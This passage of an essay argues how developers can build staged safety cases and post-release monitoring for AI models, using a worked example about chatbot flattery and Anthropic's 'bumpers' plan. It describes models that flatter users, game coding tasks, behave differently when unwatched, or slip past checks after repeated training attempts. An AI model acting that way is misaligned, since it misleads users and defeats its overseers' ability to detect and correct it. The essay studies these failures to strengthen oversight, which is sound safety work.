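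A chatbot developer could adopt the first of these almost directly, concluding that its flattery measures are wrong if they all look normal while large numbers of users complain about flattery. Ratiu and colleagues call their pattern initial work and had not yet tested it on real products, so it is better evidence of what a developer should argue than of how well the pattern prevents harm.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

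When no indicator crosses its threshold, the developer should become more confident, but it isn't obvious by how much. The earlier calculation, which gave even odds for a next stage as long as the last, applied to a developer with no idea of the failure rate. Real developers have some idea from their tests. Bayesian inference combines such prior belief with new data, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify all of those.

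Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to specify much less. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an assessor who is 80 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 and is unwilling to say more. Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system after the new data.

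Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, apply this to gradual releases. In their simplest version, the assessor gives a probability $P$ that the system never fails in the relevant way. Suppose it has completed $T$ tasks without a failure and the next stage has $r$ times as many. If the system is faulty and fails in a share $q$ of tasks, it had a chance $x=(1-q)^T$ of getting this far. The probability that the next stage will also be clean is then

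$$R = \frac{P+(1-P)\,x^{1+r}}{P+(1-P)\,x}.$$

The assessor doesn't know $x$, so they use the value between 0 and 1 that makes $R$ smallest. This worst case is an intermediate value, where failures are just rare enough not to have appeared so far. A system that failed often would already have failed, and one that fails extremely rarely would probably survive the next stage too.

Suppose an agent has completed a million tasks in a preview without deleting anything it shouldn't. The table gives the lowest probability that the next stage will also be clean:

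| Size of the next stage | Developer was 50% sure it never happens | Developer was 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tasks | 82.8% | 97.4% |
| 5 million | 65.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 million | 59.6% | 92.7% |
| 100 million | 51.6% | 90.5% |

The preview helps most when the next step is small. If the next stage is a hundred times as large, the developer learns little beyond what it already believed, because, as Bishop and colleagues put it, the method "does not create evidence out of thin air".

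The confidence horizon is the amount of future operation that past operation supports. If the developer was 90 per cent sure beforehand and accepts a 94 per cent chance of a clean run, the horizon is five times past use. The example service has 10 million conversations a day, so two weeks at 1 per cent of traffic provide 1.4 million conversations and support another 7 million. That is a week at 10 per cent of traffic but only 17 hours at full traffic, less than the day OpenAI took to restore GPT-4o's previous version. After a clean week at 10 per cent, the total is 8.4 million conversations and the horizon at full traffic is about four days. This is a good reason not to go straight from 1 per cent of users to everyone.

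The method's limits matter more for chatbots than for factory machines. Nobody should be 90 per cent sure that a language model never fails, but Bishop and colleagues allow the assessor to substitute a failure rate so low that it hardly matters over the period assessed. If the developer is 90 per cent sure that the rate is below 1 in a billion conversations, the substitution adds at most 0.7 percentage points of risk over 7 million conversations. At full traffic, it can add as much as one point every day, so the approximation soon stops working. The method also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, and a single failure destroys the confidence built up so far. The method isn't needed for common behaviour such as flattery, because the developer can count the cases.

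How much post-release evidence a safety case needs depends heavily on prior confidence that the system is safe, and developers will be tempted to exaggerate that confidence. A self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than the average American driver's. Bishop and colleagues report that an assessor who was already 90 per cent confident that the car's rate was about a hundredth of the average driver's would need only 69 million miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes this method because high prior confidence could reduce the testing to a feasible amount. But that confidence needs its own evidence, which an AI developer would have to get from pre-release tests.

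### A case about flattery in three stages

Suppose a service has 5 million adult users, who each have two conversations a day, and its current model flatters excessively in 2 per cent of conversations. Flattery is excessive when the model praises or agrees where a candid, well-informed friend would not. The developer wants to show that a new model's rate is at most 0.3 percentage points higher and doesn't grow as people keep using the model. The developer assigns users to the two models at random.

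| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Users** | 1%, for two weeks | 10%, for eight weeks | Everyone except 1%, who keep the old model for six months |
| **Claim** | If the model flatters far too much, the developer will withdraw it within two days | New users get at most 0.3 points more flattery, and the developer would catch a later rise | This still holds after eight weeks of use, and the developer would catch a slower rise |
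| **Evidence beforehand** | A replay of old conversations forecasts 2.1%; a rollback rehearsal took one day | Stage 1's comparison with the old model | Stage 2's comparison and a survey about regret |
| **Indicator** | Flattery rate, checked daily | The same, plus the rate by week of use and the share of users who regret following advice | The same, compared monthly with the 1% |
| **Threshold and action** | Above 4% on any day: automatic rollback | The same | Above 4%, or a monthly comparison that fails: rollback within a day unless the board's safety committee stops it and publishes its reasons |
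| **Condition for the next stage** | The plausible range for the difference stays below 0.3 points | The same in the eighth week, with regret at most 1 point higher | None |

The claim for Stage 1 is modest because the pre-release evidence is imprecise. If the forecast is off by a factor of 1.5, as the median forecast in OpenAI's study was, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.2 per cent, so the developer can't yet promise a difference of 0.3 points, but it can promise to react. If the forecast is wrong by a factor of ten and the true rate is 21 per cent, about 38,000 extra conversations will contain excessive flattery before the rollback is complete, compared with 3.8 million at full traffic. The developer should explain why 38,000 is acceptable. If one in a thousand of those conversations led someone to do something they seriously regretted, 38 people would be affected.

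During Stage 1, the developer grades one conversation a week from each of the 50,000 people with the new model, and the same number from people with the old model. This measures the difference in flattery to within about 0.13 points. The new model will almost certainly pass if the two are equally flattering, but has only about a 2 or 3 per cent chance of passing if it is worse by the full 0.3 points.

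Stage 1 provides no evidence about what happens after the second week of use. In Stage 2, the developer grades one conversation a week from each of 100,000 people in each group and looks at the rate in their eighth week. It also asks 20,000 volunteers in each group whether they regret something they did on the chatbot's advice a month earlier. If about 4 per cent say yes, the survey measures the difference between groups to within 0.4 points. Most of the evidence about slow effects comes from this stage, when a rollback is still fairly easy.

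The developer should also write down in advance what would defeat the case, even if every indicator stayed within its limit:

- Testers who don't know which model they are using find flattery in the new one that the grader misses. The grader's results then no longer support the claim.
- Somebody used the grader to train the new model or to choose it from several candidates.
- Flattery rises to 3.5 per cent with both models. The comparison looks fine, and the rate is still below the 4 per cent limit.
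- People who dislike the new model stop using it, and the rate describes only those who stayed.
- An engineer changes the memory feature halfway through a stage. The earlier results then concern a different product, and the stage has to start again.
- A second rehearsal of the rollback takes three days, so the estimate of 38,000 was too low.

The safety case covers only adults using one app, so it doesn't support releasing the model to children or selling it to a company that runs a helpline. OpenAI could not have written even the first column for its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, because it had no measure of flattery.

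### Hazards, earlier decisions and leftover risk

Feakins and colleagues would probably object that this case starts too late, with a finished model and the question of whether to release it. They want developers to begin with the hazards, remove those they can, reduce the others, and have a named "risk owner" decide whether to accept the remaining risk. In one of their examples, training on human feedback can make a model less likely to produce dangerous material but more likely to flatter, and the risk owner may accept that trade-off. In the invented case, the 2 per cent is just the old model's rate, and nobody has decided to accept it.

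British safety regulation also requires companies to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that reducing it further would cost grossly more than it was worth. A model that is no worse than its predecessor can fail this test. The case above would still hold even if the developer knew that dropping users' ratings from training would halve the flattery, but kept them because they increased use. The developer can fill this serious gap by adding to the case the training decisions that affect flattery, the options it rejected and why, and the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk.

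Feakins and colleagues note that some safety-case researchers consider only disasters with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A developer that adopts this definition will never write a safety case about flattery. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a company produces a safety case mainly to approve a decision it has already made. Safety performance indicators should make this harder, because anyone who sees the weekly figures can tell when a claim has failed. But they could encourage a different kind of paper safety, in which a developer presents indicators that are within their limits instead of an argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published sketch about cyberattacks for a similar fault, because it cites evidence for a claim without explaining why the evidence supports it.

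### A model that behaves well until conditions change

A clean stage, however long, can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one that behaves well throughout it. This is the same limit as in Srivastava's theorem. Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't remove it, because the method assumes that the next stage's tasks resemble the last stage's.

The change may be ordinary, such as a new tool, a longer memory, or customers who connect the model to other agents. The developer can list what will differ in the next stage and introduce as much of it as possible while the group is still small. If everyone will eventually get the memory feature, the first 1 per cent of users should have it too. The developer can't do this for conditions that exist only at full scale, or for a model that behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching. In those cases, the safety case has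 to rely on other evidence, such as how the developer trained the model or what researchers find when they examine its internal workings, and it should state how weak that evidence currently is.

Conditions also change when companies relax their own safeguards. Denney and Pai describe how this could happen with aircraft that steer themselves along the ground. In good weather on a wide runway, operators might let the aircraft stray further from the centre line so that they clear the runway sooner. If nothing goes wrong, operators may relax something else, and the risk rises without an accident to reveal it. Safety engineers call this practical drift. Similarly, an AI developer that has had no alerts for six months may halve the number of people who review them. Its safety case should therefore include indicators for the safeguards, such as the share of alerts that someone reviews within a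 day.

### Harms that must not happen even once

The stage-by-stage reply fails if a single failure would be a catastrophe, because then no stage is small enough. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give an example with a new aircraft. Its makers have an argument that the chance of an accident is at most one in a million per flight, and they are 90 per cent sure that the argument is correct. If it is wrong, the chance could be anything up to 1. The most that they can claim for the first flight is therefore a risk of at most

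$$0.9 \times 10^{-6} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.1.$$

Safe flights gradually lower this bound, which helps somewhat when one accident would be tragic but limited, but not when society can't risk the harm while the evidence accumulates. Bishop and colleagues suggest lowering the initial risk by adding backup arguments for weaker claims that can be held with more confidence.

*Probing the Improbable* (2008) makes the same point about the safety reports for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and estimates that many arguments have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues limits the chance of a catastrophe to 1 in 10 million per year. If the argument that a system meets this limit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the developer must also show that the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 even if the argument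 is wrong. Few developers try to support this second claim, although it is easier to support than the first.

Evidence gathered after release can still count against such a safety case. If a filter stops the model from giving someone real help with a biological weapon, the near miss hurts nobody, but the claim that the model would refuse is false. A year without near misses does little to establish a limit of one in ten million. A developer should therefore monitor for near misses from the first day but give their absence almost no weight in the decision to release. If the evidence from before release isn't enough, the developer shouldn't start the first stage.

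### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes relying less on a finished safety argument and more on catching mistakes. The developer trains a model and examines it in many ways, such as studying its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If the developer finds a sign of misalignment, it looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier point in training, and tries again. Once the model seems well aligned, the developer releases it but keeps monitoring, and repeats the process if a serious warning sign appears. In one early example, Anthropic noticed partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 gaming their coding tasks and partly fixed this by adjusting the training.

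The essay concedes that this approach "largely gives up" on highly confident, principled arguments for safety, because powerful models will probably arrive before anyone understands alignment well enough to make such arguments. It predicts that half a dozen good detection methods will be enough for models at about the level of human experts, but not for models that reason far better than people do.

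The bumpers plan and a staged safety case both assume that monitoring would catch a failure and that the developer would act on it. The main difference is that a failed indicator in the flattery case refutes a claim the developer made in advance, while a failure under the bumpers plan leads to another attempt, and the developer succeeds when the warnings stop.

Repeated attempts can weaken the checks, as Anthropic acknowledges. A developer with a full set of excellent checks might repeat the process thousands of times without weakening them much, but with only two or three checks, a handful of attempts could produce a model that evades them. To illustrate part of the problem, suppose the checks miss 5 per cent of misaligned models and pass every good one, and the developer keeps trying until a model passes. If half of the attempts produce a misaligned model, the one that passes has about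 a 5 per cent chance of being misaligned. If nine in ten do, the chance rises to 31 per cent. A long series of failures is therefore a reason to trust the eventual success less, unless the developer understood and fixed what had gone wrong.

Anthropic also recommends testing the checks by having researchers deliberately build a misaligned model and try to get it past the checks. If the model passes, the checks need work. Catching it is only indirect evidence of safety, because a real misaligned model might differ from anything the researchers thought to build.

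The bumpers plan is a reasonable description of how developers work when they can't yet explain why a model is aligned, but it doesn't specify when a model has passed enough checks for a particular release. A safety case can specify this, and a developer can use both. A developer following the plan could record in its safety case how many attempts it made, which check each one failed, and what it changed afterwards. It could also reserve one check for the end, as a developer reserves a grader for the canary.
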